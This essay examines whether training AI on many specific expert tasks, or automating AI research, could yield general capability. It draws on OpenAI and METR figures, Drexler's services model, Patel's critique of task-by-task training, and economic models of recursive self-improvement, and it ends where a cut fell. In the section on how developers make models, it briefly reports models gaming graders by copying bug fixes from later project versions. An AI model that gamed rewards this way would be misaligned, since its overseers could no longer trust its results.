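# Whether automating specific expert tasks can yield general AI capability

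## What the question asks

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now train their models on particular kinds of expert work, such as writing software, building financial models and running machine-learning experiments. The AI models have become good at much of this work. Some researchers expect these gains to lead to a system that can do nearly any intellectual work. Others expect them to produce a large set of tools that are useful only for the jobs they were designed to do.

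OpenAI is a convenient case because it publishes figures on how its own researchers use its models. The researchers hand assignments to coding agents, which are language models that can run programs, read the results and keep working for hours. The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents finished, without human help, 46% of the assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves a finished model to its users. They also struggled with planning experiments and with research judgment.

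If all of those numbers rose to 99%, the agent would write code and run experiments about as well as the people who built it. But those numbers wouldn't show whether it was generally capable. The same model might draft a merger agreement or plan a wetland survey on the first try, or it might need months of separate training for each.

### Expert tasks and general capability

An expert task is a bounded piece of work that normally needs a trained person, such as debugging a training run. General capability is the ability to do most kinds of intellectual work at an expert level, including work the system wasn't specifically trained to do.

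The first definition is fairly uncontroversial. The second is one choice among several, because writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) disagree about what level of performance to require and what to count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, grades performance and generality separately and treats autonomy as a third matter. The "expert" grade means at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that this framework treated generality as a yes-or-no property. They proposed five degrees of generality instead, the highest covering every human cognitive task, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

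*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the score. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, got 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The test deliberately leaves out specialised professional knowledge, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to audit a bank. Conversely, *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) says a narrow system might have huge economic effects in fields such as protein folding and drug discovery without coming near general intelligence.

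According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that with enough training data developers can give a system skill without giving it any general ability to reason.

These choices can decide the answer before any evidence comes in. If general capability just means covering a long list of tasks, enough training produces it by definition. But success on any number of trained tasks can't prove Chollet's version, the ability to cope with the unfamiliar, because the training itself might explain each success. The definition above requires both expert work across most fields, which is more than Hendrycks and colleagues ask, and competence where there was no specific training. A model that handles a thousand trained tasks but fails on the next unfamiliar one doesn't meet it, however much money the model earns.

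### How developers make the models

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers adjust a very large network until it predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a predictor, or "compressor", and says that later steps bring out its abilities. Pretraining covers subjects as different as immunology and contract law without anyone having to choose them, because people have written about both.

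The second stage, reinforcement learning, is narrower. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, give examples of such tasks. In one, the model must build a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. In another, the model must fix a bug in a software project, and the grader runs the project's tests. The simulated setting and its scored tasks make up a reinforcement learning environment.

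A training task can't be too easy or too hard for the model. The model learns by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task, so a task it always fails or always passes teaches it nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% at the start of training. The grader also has to be hard to fool. Models sometimes find the fix for a bug by looking at later versions of the same project, which earns the reward without using the skill being trained. Both requirements favour work with results that can be checked, and the results of much expert work can't be, at least not quickly.

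People with professional training write many of these tasks. Mercor recruits experts for AI laboratories, and its job advertisement *Environmental Scientist* offers $1,150 to $1,450 per completed task. The scientist must build a realistic digital workspace containing site assessments and permit applications, then design multi-step problems based on real work. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and the training company Mechanize estimates that the computing to train on each one costs about $2,400 more. At $2,000 per task plus computing, a million tasks would cost about $4.4 billion, under a quarter of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026. Cost alone therefore doesn't rule out very long lists of tasks. The interviewees worried more about quality control and about finding people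 able to manage the experts.

### Three routes

The most literal route is to automate expert tasks one after another until few are left. This partly resembles the researcher Eric Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a supplier of training environments describes a commercial version. The supplier says that the barrier to automating everything a person does on a laptop is covering all the applications and tasks in the economy, and that its experts worked 2.5 million hours on this in a single quarter. Because the supplier sells this work, its belief that the work is the main barrier warrants some skepticism.

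If automating one task after another is building general capability, models should complete a growing share of tasks alone across many occupations, and each new occupation should take fewer resources to add than the last. It would count against this view if models kept failing at some tasks, especially if nobody can score those tasks automatically, or if new tasks appeared as fast as developers automated existing ones.

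With transfer, the list of tasks to train on can be much shorter, because training on some tasks improves performance on others that were never in the training. The standard hope is that practice at mathematics and programming teaches habits, such as checking one's work or breaking a problem into parts, that also help with writing a legal brief. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than others. This is one person's impression, though that person sells such tasks.

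A clean test would take two copies of one pretrained model, train only one of them on code, and compare the two on something remote, such as contract review. If coding skill transfers, the trained copy should do better. Comparing released models is much less informative, because developers train them on many fields at once and also change the pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. If he is right, a recent model may have become better at law mostly because of better pretraining, not practice at coding.

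There is some evidence about judgment, where transfer would matter most. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included open-ended work in the tests published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show the level that models have reached, but they are only weak evidence against transfer, because a model could have gained a good deal from its training on code and still fall short of METR's staff.

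The third route, automated AI research, requires automating only one occupation. If AI systems can design, test and train better AI systems, they might find methods that produce general capability, without people having to automate each of the other occupations themselves. OpenAI is openly trying this. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

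Automating AI research would look like a route to general capability if AI progress sped up without a matching increase in researchers or computing power, and AI also got better at work unrelated to AI. The route would look doubtful if agents took over more and more of the research and the pace stayed the same. It could also succeed only in part, with fast gains in the skills that improve algorithms and slow gains elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats this possibility formally as a split between narrow and broad capabilities.

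Many writers call this third route "recursive self-improvement". In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR point out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for faster-than-exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as human labour and computing power do not grow. Full automation of research would not guarantee this acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the automated researchers improve.

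### Assisting a researcher and replacing one

Claims about automation often confuse what AI could do with what it does. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company might still employ people for such work because of regulation or slow adoption, so their employment doesn't show that AI can't do it. Readers probably make the opposite mistake more often, concluding that a job has gone because a model passed a test of one skill. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They note that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and mostly neglect the choice of ideas. Benchmark scores also don't reflect the difficulty of fitting a model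 into a real organisation.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer scale. Denain, Kwon and Ho split the work of an AI laboratory into more than sixty tasks and rated AI's part in each from 0 to 5. At 2, the AI assists while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, under supervision, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement. The ratings are their own judgments, and they acknowledge that the list of tasks may change. For example, AI researchers might never need to write the summary memos that human researchers do.

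AI can speed up research substantially without replacing researchers. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI. Yet Anthropic's staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants. Similarly, OpenAI researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some pretraining specialists had developed ideas jointly with an agent, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

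### Inputs and yardsticks

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and try out ideas. Experimental compute, the part used to try out ideas, is larger than outsiders might guess. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more compute yields 0.4% more output, the elasticity is 0.4. The most important elasticity for the third route is how strongly better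 models speed up the search for better algorithms, and nobody has measured it well.

One measure of capability that recurs in this debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI, using its own version of the index, gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. The index can track the pace of progress but can't show which of the three routes produced it.

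Kwa and colleagues (2025) defined METR's time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes with 50% success, so it measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models reach about a working week. That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's 46% success rate on real assignments of two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes gaps of this kind as evidence that benchmarks favour tidy, mechanically checkable problems and badly overstate what AI can do in messy ones. He may well be right that benchmarks overstate ability, but the size of the gap is harder to judge because OpenAI's researchers choose which assignments to hand over, and they may hand over harder ones as the agents improve.

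## Arguments for and against general capability from many automated tasks

The idea that many limited AI systems could add up to general capability is older than today's training methods. Drexler (2019) set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, just before OpenAI published GPT-2. Developers were building systems that each did a job for somebody, such as translating a text or recognising speech. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of these, which he called "comprehensive AI services", could do everything people expected of a single machine that pursued its own goals and kept rewriting itself. Writers on very advanced AI usually imagined such a machine, and Drexler thought this was a mistake.

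### Drexler's argument, step by step

Drexler's case for generality has five steps:

1. AI systems are valuable for the tasks they perform for a client, which he calls services.
2. Research and development, including AI research, is itself a set of tasks, such as designing a network, building a benchmark, running tests and asking users what they want.
3. AI will gradually automate these tasks, so new services will become faster and cheaper to make.
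4. Once AI does nearly all of the development, people can ask for a service that doesn't exist yet and get it.
5. General intelligence is the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. The collection therefore has it, even if no single system in the collection does.

Few people dispute that AI research consists of tasks, and Drexler could already cite programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to decide what those programs searched through. He expected fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time, but thought that automating even narrow parts of the search could greatly speed up testing those ideas.

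Drexler expects AI to take over the parts of AI research that people still do. He reasons that if advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, they will automate these tasks too. The argument is valid, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that AI will become general, because they have no reason to accept its premise. It does show that AI research isn't special. If automation spreads everywhere, it will reach AI research along the way and speed up the automation of whatever remains. Drexler considers this the most direct path to what I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion", with no need for a machine that rewrites itself.

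A doubter might accept only that AI can learn to do AI research. The argument then depends on whether an excellent AI developer could build a service for any occupation. Excellent human developers can't do that yet, partly because some work leaves few records to train on and some gives no clear result for months. Drexler's development services can learn from the outside world by questioning clients, monitoring products in use and pooling the experience of many copies, as a maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. This makes his claim more believable, but some new services can be developed only as fast as that experience accumulates.

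Drexler describes how a collection of limited systems could handle an unfamiliar request. He imagines a map on which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a patch. Suppose a sawmill wants a program that grades planks from photographs. The system first looks for an existing service nearby on the map, perhaps one that finds flaws in sheet glass. If nothing is close enough, a general training procedure uses data, computing power and time to produce a new service. If that fails too, AI research services look for a better network design, training method or dataset. Each fallback can handle more tasks but is slower and uses more resources.

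Drexler can call this general intelligence because he separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for how well she learns, but an expert for what she can do. He points out that if a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, people would still recognise her intelligence. AI developers routinely separate the two, since the learning happens in training and the released model can then stay fixed. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but this would matter less to Drexler than to someone who wants a single general system, because another part of the collection could do the learning.

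Whether a collection of automated tasks is general in any useful sense depends on how quickly and cheaply new tasks can be added. An AI company's staff can already build many new services on request if the customer will wait months and pay for the experts, but nobody would call the company's current model general for that reason. If the same request took an afternoon and no experts, a customer could hardly tell the collection from a single system that was good at everything.

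### What large language models changed

Drexler wrote that "generality is a challenge, not a default". He thought it would be surprising if one network design were the best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating English into French. Many readers took this to mean that there would be separate systems, each built for one task, and that automation would spread gradually from the tasks that are cheapest to automate to the most expensive.

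Large pretrained models made it look wasteful to train a separate system for each task. Suppose a company wants to automate a thousand tasks. Training a system from scratch for each one, at $1 billion each, would cost $1 trillion. Training one broad model for $10 billion and adapting it to each task for $10 million would cost $20 billion. The company would spend half of that before automating anything, so it may then automate the tasks in quick succession. Specialised systems adapted from the general model still make sense because small models are cheaper to run, and a translation service doesn't need a model that could manage a factory.

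Drexler revisited his report after GPT-4 came out. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one technology could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He accepted that this weakened his argument that a single general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. He still thought his abstract model fitted well, because developers adapt broad models to particular jobs with further training and instructions.

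A shared pretrained base reduces the work needed to train a model on each new task. It also makes it harder to tell how much training on many tasks contributes to general capability. If a model does a thousand jobs well, that may be mostly because of pretraining and not the thousand sets of exercises. Where pretraining helps little, each new task still takes a lot of work. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, notes that developers must construct most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch, often with a lot of labour.

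### Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks the labour going into teaching models specific skills is a bad sign. If models will soon learn on the job under their own direction, he argues, there is no point in teaching them each skill beforehand, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. By AGI he means something like the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which he expects within a decade or two.

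Patel compares AI with people, who don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use. He gives robotics as another example. A person with very little training can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the hardware is already good enough. Companies still go into a thousand homes to collect data on folding laundry because they have no program that learns as a person does. Patel also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares paying doctors and PhDs for worked examples to the old "expert systems", for which companies paid experts to turn their thinking into code. Millidge concluded that models still lack the core of learning that AGI would need, though this changed his forecast only slightly.

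Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel doesn't deny this, but he argues that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small task. He thinks that a working day contains about a hundred things that need judgment or local knowledge, and that they change from one day to the next, so no fixed set of skills can automate even one job.

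Drexler and Patel disagree about how much money and work it takes to automate each remaining task. Drexler expects a development service to automate tasks such as classifying one laboratory's dots. If that takes a few dollars and a few minutes of the biologist's time, it doesn't matter that jobs contain a hundred such tasks. If it takes thousands of labelled slides and an engineer, Patel is right and most of these tasks will remain unautomated.

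### Do the two options cover every case?

Learning on the job comes in degrees, even though the two options, that models will soon do it or that they won't, cover every case. Patel himself predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, meaning that a model keeps learning after its release. He thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. On that timeline, there is a long period in which models learn a little from their work but careful training beforehand still makes them much better.

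Even if AI that learns well on the job is close, training on specific tasks could be worthwhile as a temporary measure. A company that expects a much better learner in three years still has products to sell until then. It may also be cheaper to teach a common skill once, during training, than to have every copy learn it for each customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but replies that people underestimate how many of a job's skills are specific to one company or situation.

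Training on many tasks may produce the ability to learn on the job. Patel later adopted a similar view. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes agents that can get oriented in an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and recover from mistakes because developers trained them on so many tasks. This makes them competent enough to start getting real experience. An agent might work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or down, and pass on what it learned to the underlying model. Training on tasks would then be useful as a step toward continual learning. The argument doesn't justify every training task, because drills in one version of Excel mostly prepare an agent to use Excel, while practice at persisting through errors may prepare it for anything.

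Patel also argues that the companies' spending shows they expect their models to keep generalising poorly, because automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. This inference is weak because, at the task prices that Barber and Denain reported, a company could reasonably pay for such training to earn money from consultants even if it believed a general learner was near.

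The second half of the dilemma also has problems, because AGI might not need the kind of learning Patel has in mind. A language model can learn within a session from documents, corrections and the results of its own attempts, even though its trained parameters stay the same. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If one session could hold six months of experience, the model might never need to change its parameters on the job. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents this as part of the bet AI companies are making. On this view, it hardly matters that training requires about a million times as many examples as a person would need, because the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

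The obstacle is memory. A model stores a detailed record of everything in its current session, and in Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, this record grows by 320 kilobytes for every token, or fragment of text. During training, the same model stores less than a tenth of a bit per token. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so an hour of watching a colleague's screen would need roughly 320 gigabytes. Developers have found ways to compress the record, and Patel doesn't think network design is the main obstacle. He thinks models have to store what they learn in a session in their parameters, as people keep the useful intuitions from a year's work and forget most of the individual days.

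One existing method for doing this is self-distillation, in which developers train the original model to make the same predictions as a copy that has a long session's experience in its working memory. This doesn't require an automatic grader, but the copy must have learned the right things during the session. The method is a promising answer to part of the problem, but changing a model's parameters usually takes far more examples than learning within a session. Patel knows of no product that learns different things for different users in this way. Successful products learn the same thing from enormous numbers of people. For example, the programming tool Cursor improves its suggestions by predicting which edits users will accept, across more than 400 million requests a day.

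### Letting AI write the exercises

AI might also create its own training tasks. An agent that struggles with a task at work could turn it into an exercise, write a grader, and train on it. It would need to understand the problem well enough to pose it and check an answer, which is often easier than finding one. Each round of practice might let it pose harder problems. If this worked across many fields, companies could keep adding skills until AI did most jobs, even if it still learned much less efficiently than a person. That would refute the second half of Patel's dilemma, because AGI in his sense would have arrived without a human-like learner.

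Automating programming seems likely to help AI learn some other kinds of work. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* explains that good practice has to be repeatable as well as checkable. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a programming problem at once, but Amazon will detect and block them if they keep trying the same checkout on its website. Developers therefore build imitations of websites and office programs. This takes a lot of labour now, but it is programming work, and coding agents are improving at it. Models might also practise inside simulations they make themselves. For example, EfficientZero plays dozens of imagined games for each step of a real Atari game, so with two hours of play on an unfamiliar game it would probably beat a human novice.

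Elections and court cases are much harder to train on, because the result takes months and nobody can rerun a campaign to see whether a different speech would have changed it. An agent could invent a simulated election, but training on it would teach what wins in the simulation, not necessarily in a real election. Even the macrophage exercise needs somebody to identify which dots on this laboratory's slides are macrophages. The grader must also be hard to fool, and spotting the likely tricks usually takes knowledge of the field. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a similarly cautious view, that sudden breakthroughs in AI generating its own training data are possible but there is no particular reason to expect them in the short term.

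### Could a narrow researcher invent a general learner?

The most ambitious reply to Patel relies on automated AI research. Its supporters accept that today's models learn poorly, but they expect a company to run a million copies of an automated researcher until one finds a method for learning efficiently from experience.

Patel finds this "super implausible". He calls the system "automated Ilya", after OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and compares the plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and he doesn't see how a researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve it, however many copies there were.

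This argument isn't strong as stated, because an inventor doesn't need to have the property she builds into her invention. Drexler separates learning from competence, and on that distinction a fixed system could be extremely good at designing and testing learning methods without using any of them itself. The problem also suits automated research better than most, since a system can try a new method on a small model and count the examples the method needs. However, a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and checking that takes much more computing power.

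Patel could make the better argument that research itself may require learning on the job. A researcher can spend months on a question nobody has studied, and has to change her mind after a few confusing results. If models can't learn from so little evidence, they may program very well and still choose the wrong experiments. OpenAI reports that its agents have trouble planning experiments, which is consistent with this concern. But this is one company's report on its current agents, and training could improve their ability to choose experiments, as it can other skills.

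He also argues as though the automated researcher would have to work alone. Human researchers could supply the ideas while AI tested far more of them than people can now, much as Drexler expected. A century without success would then be weaker evidence that future research will fail, because most researchers in that century had neither the computing power nor AI assistants.

There is little sign yet that the missing method is coming. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from few examples during training, and thinks they improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data. The large gains in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues report don't refute this, because they are savings in computing power, and a model could need far less of it to reach a given level while still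 needing nearly as many examples.

### What each side needs to be true

Drexler's argument depends on the cost of developing a new service falling until even small, local tasks are worth automating. AI companies could measure this by recording the expert hours, examples, computing power and days needed to automate each new occupation. Counting automated tasks isn't enough, because companies tend to start with the easy ones.

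Patel's argument holds only if most jobs depend on local skills that models can't learn from previous training or within a session. Someone could test this at the biologist's laboratory by giving a model and a new human assistant the same slides and spoken corrections, then counting how many corrections each needs to reach the same accuracy. Repeating the test in offices and workshops would show how unusual the macrophage problem is. If a model trained elsewhere needed only a few corrections, much of his case against accumulation would fail, whether or not the model's parameters changed. Experiments on transfer are also relevant because they show how much of what a model learned from other work helps with a new task.

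A narrow AI researcher could lead to general capability only if its weakness at learning doesn't spoil its research. Proponents of this route can test part of that condition now by asking AI agents to find methods that let models learn from fewer examples, then checking whether the methods work on larger models and unfamiliar tasks. Success would be strong evidence for their view. Failure over a year or two would be harder to interpret, because nobody knows how difficult it is to get a machine to learn from few examples, even though children show that such learning is possible.

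## Economic models of partly automated research

AI may take over most of AI research well before it takes over all of it. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. That work now takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and runs about 5.3 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it can never run more than ten times as fast.

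Computer scientists use Amdahl's Law to work out how much a faster component can speed up a whole system. Early improvements to the component help a lot, but later ones add little. If AI did 90 days of a 100-day project a hundred times as fast, the project would run 9.2 times as fast. Another tenfold improvement would raise that only to 9.9. After that, the only way to go much faster is to automate some of the remaining 10 days. With 5 days left, the limit is twentyfold, and with 1 day left, it is a hundredfold. This matters because OpenAI's agents are good at monitoring training runs but struggle to plan experiments.

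### Research as a set of tasks

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled economic growth in which machines gradually take over tasks from people, both in research and in ordinary production. Their results depend heavily on whether the tasks are complementary, meaning that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, a drug company with a million candidate molecules and one clinic can test them in people only as fast as that clinic can run trials.

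Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a model of this kind to ask how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress. The answer depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how complementary the tasks are. He illustrates complementarity with two equally important inputs, each starting at 1. When only one input grows, the result can rise without limit if it is the geometric mean of the two, but it never exceeds 2 if it is the harmonic mean, the average in Amdahl's Law.

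Even with the harmonic mean, a laboratory can do somewhat better than the 100-day project by reallocating its budget. Suppose it spends a third of its budget on machines and two thirds on people, roughly the split in official US and OECD figures. If every machine became infinitely productive, the machine tasks would no longer slow research down, and research would be 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could then spend the saved third of its budget on people, which would speed up the remaining tasks by another factor of 1.5 and make research 2.25 times as fast overall. But the machines include microscopes and particle accelerators, which AI would not make infinitely productive. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, research becomes 1.44 times as fast.

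Full automation by itself may not do much better. If machines start with half of the tasks and then take over the rest at their current average productivity, progress again becomes 2.25 times as fast. Much larger gains require AI that is both far more productive and able to do far more of the work. If machines were infinitely productive and took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress would be four times as fast. If they took over about half, it would be ten times as fast, and if they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast.

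Benjamin Jones has two reasons for thinking that research tasks are this complementary. The first is an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found that the typical field was close to the harmonic mean. That study compared groups of people, however, so it is indirect evidence about machines. The second is that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that pace. This is convincing evidence that speeding up one task isn't enough, but weaker evidence about what would happen if most tasks sped up at once.

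He expects the effects to differ greatly between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all of the work is thinking, so very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, the need for experiments would slow progress. AI research is probably in between. Much of it is programming, but researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes a lot of computing power.

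### Good's claim

These calculations cover a single improvement in AI, but an improved AI can also do the next round of AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that there would "then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

The first part is hard to dispute, since designing machines is intellectual work and Good's machine would be better at that than people are. The second part doesn't follow. Suppose the tenth improvement to a machine takes twice as much research as the ninth, but the ninth made the machine only 50% better at research. The machine will then take longer to find the tenth improvement than it took to find the ninth, even with no people involved.

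Aghion and his co-authors turned Good's claim into a simple test, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, describe. A machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on how capable it already is, and one parameter sets whether the returns are increasing or decreasing. One way to write this is

rate of increase of A = A^p

where A is capability and p is the parameter. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

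- If p is 0.5, the second doubling takes about 1.4 years and the third takes 2. The machine keeps improving itself, but ever more slowly in percentage terms.
- If p is 1, every doubling takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If p is 1.5, the second doubling takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. The doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 3.4 years.

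No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so the equation would have to stop applying before then, though progress could still accelerate dramatically first. In all three cases the machine does all of its own research, so full automation doesn't determine which one occurs. That depends on whether the machine gets better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find.

### From better algorithms to better AI researchers

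Cunningham and colleagues build a more detailed version in steps. They begin with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A now be algorithmic efficiency, and let L be the amount of human research labour. Up to a constant, the Jones equation is

new improvement per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces 41% more improvement per year. The exponent 1−β has the same role as p in Good's case. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, and the percentage growth of A slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Economists have found that 1−β is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there has taken more and more research.

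The next step adds AI capability, C. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and a more capable model helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. To get its strength, they multiply the elasticities along it, because any change has to pass through each link in turn. Better algorithms also affect further improvement directly, as in the Jones equation, so algorithmic progress sustains its own acceleration when

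(elasticity of improvement to A) + (elasticity of improvement to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

The left side is the total elasticity, the percentage by which the yearly amount of improvement rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, with researchers and computing power held constant. It has to exceed 1 because A itself has grown by 1%. If yearly improvement rises by less than that, it shrinks relative to A, and percentage growth slows.

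Suppose, for illustration, that making algorithms 1% more efficient directly raises yearly improvement by 0.4%. It also makes models 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises yearly improvement by 0.5%, so this loop adds another 0.4%. AI is contributing to research, but percentage growth still slows over time because the total, 0.8%, is below 1%. If each 1% of capability instead raised yearly improvement by 0.9%, because models had become more useful in research, the loop would add 0.72% and the total would be 1.12%. Progress would then keep speeding up even with the same human researchers and computers.

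Meeting this condition doesn't depend on full automation. The total could exceed 1 while people still did part of the research, or stay at 0.8 after they had all left. In a rough calibration, the same economists put the total below the threshold at present. The total can also change over time because the elasticities can change. If people still have to choose the experiments, or if computing power for the experiments runs short, more capable models will add less to research, as in the 100-day project.

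A shortage of training compute can break the loop at a different point. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to the scale of training that a company can afford:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute. If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 20 has no effect. They include this case because Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had mostly favoured large training runs. But they also suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because computing power kept growing. If it stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well in smaller runs.

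In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) independently arrives at a similar threshold of 1. He compares how much an improvement in AI boosts later research with how quickly research gets harder. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 they fade.

His model also includes the time it takes to turn an improvement into a working successor. If the ratio is 2 and this takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much money and staff the company adds. Progress can't accelerate arbitrarily fast unless companies shorten the development cycle.

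In Burtsev's model, fast progress is also poor evidence that AI is amplifying itself, because a company can progress quickly by hiring people and buying chips while its ratio stays below 1. If a company's ratio is slightly above 1, its progress could still look ordinary for some time.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose an industry has two companies, and an advance at either one leads to a further advance 0.6 times as large at the same company and another 0.5 times as large at its rival. Each company's advances would fade if it worked alone, but together the two companies get 1.1 units of new advance for every unit they start with, so the industry's progress amplifies itself.

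### Narrow and broad capabilities

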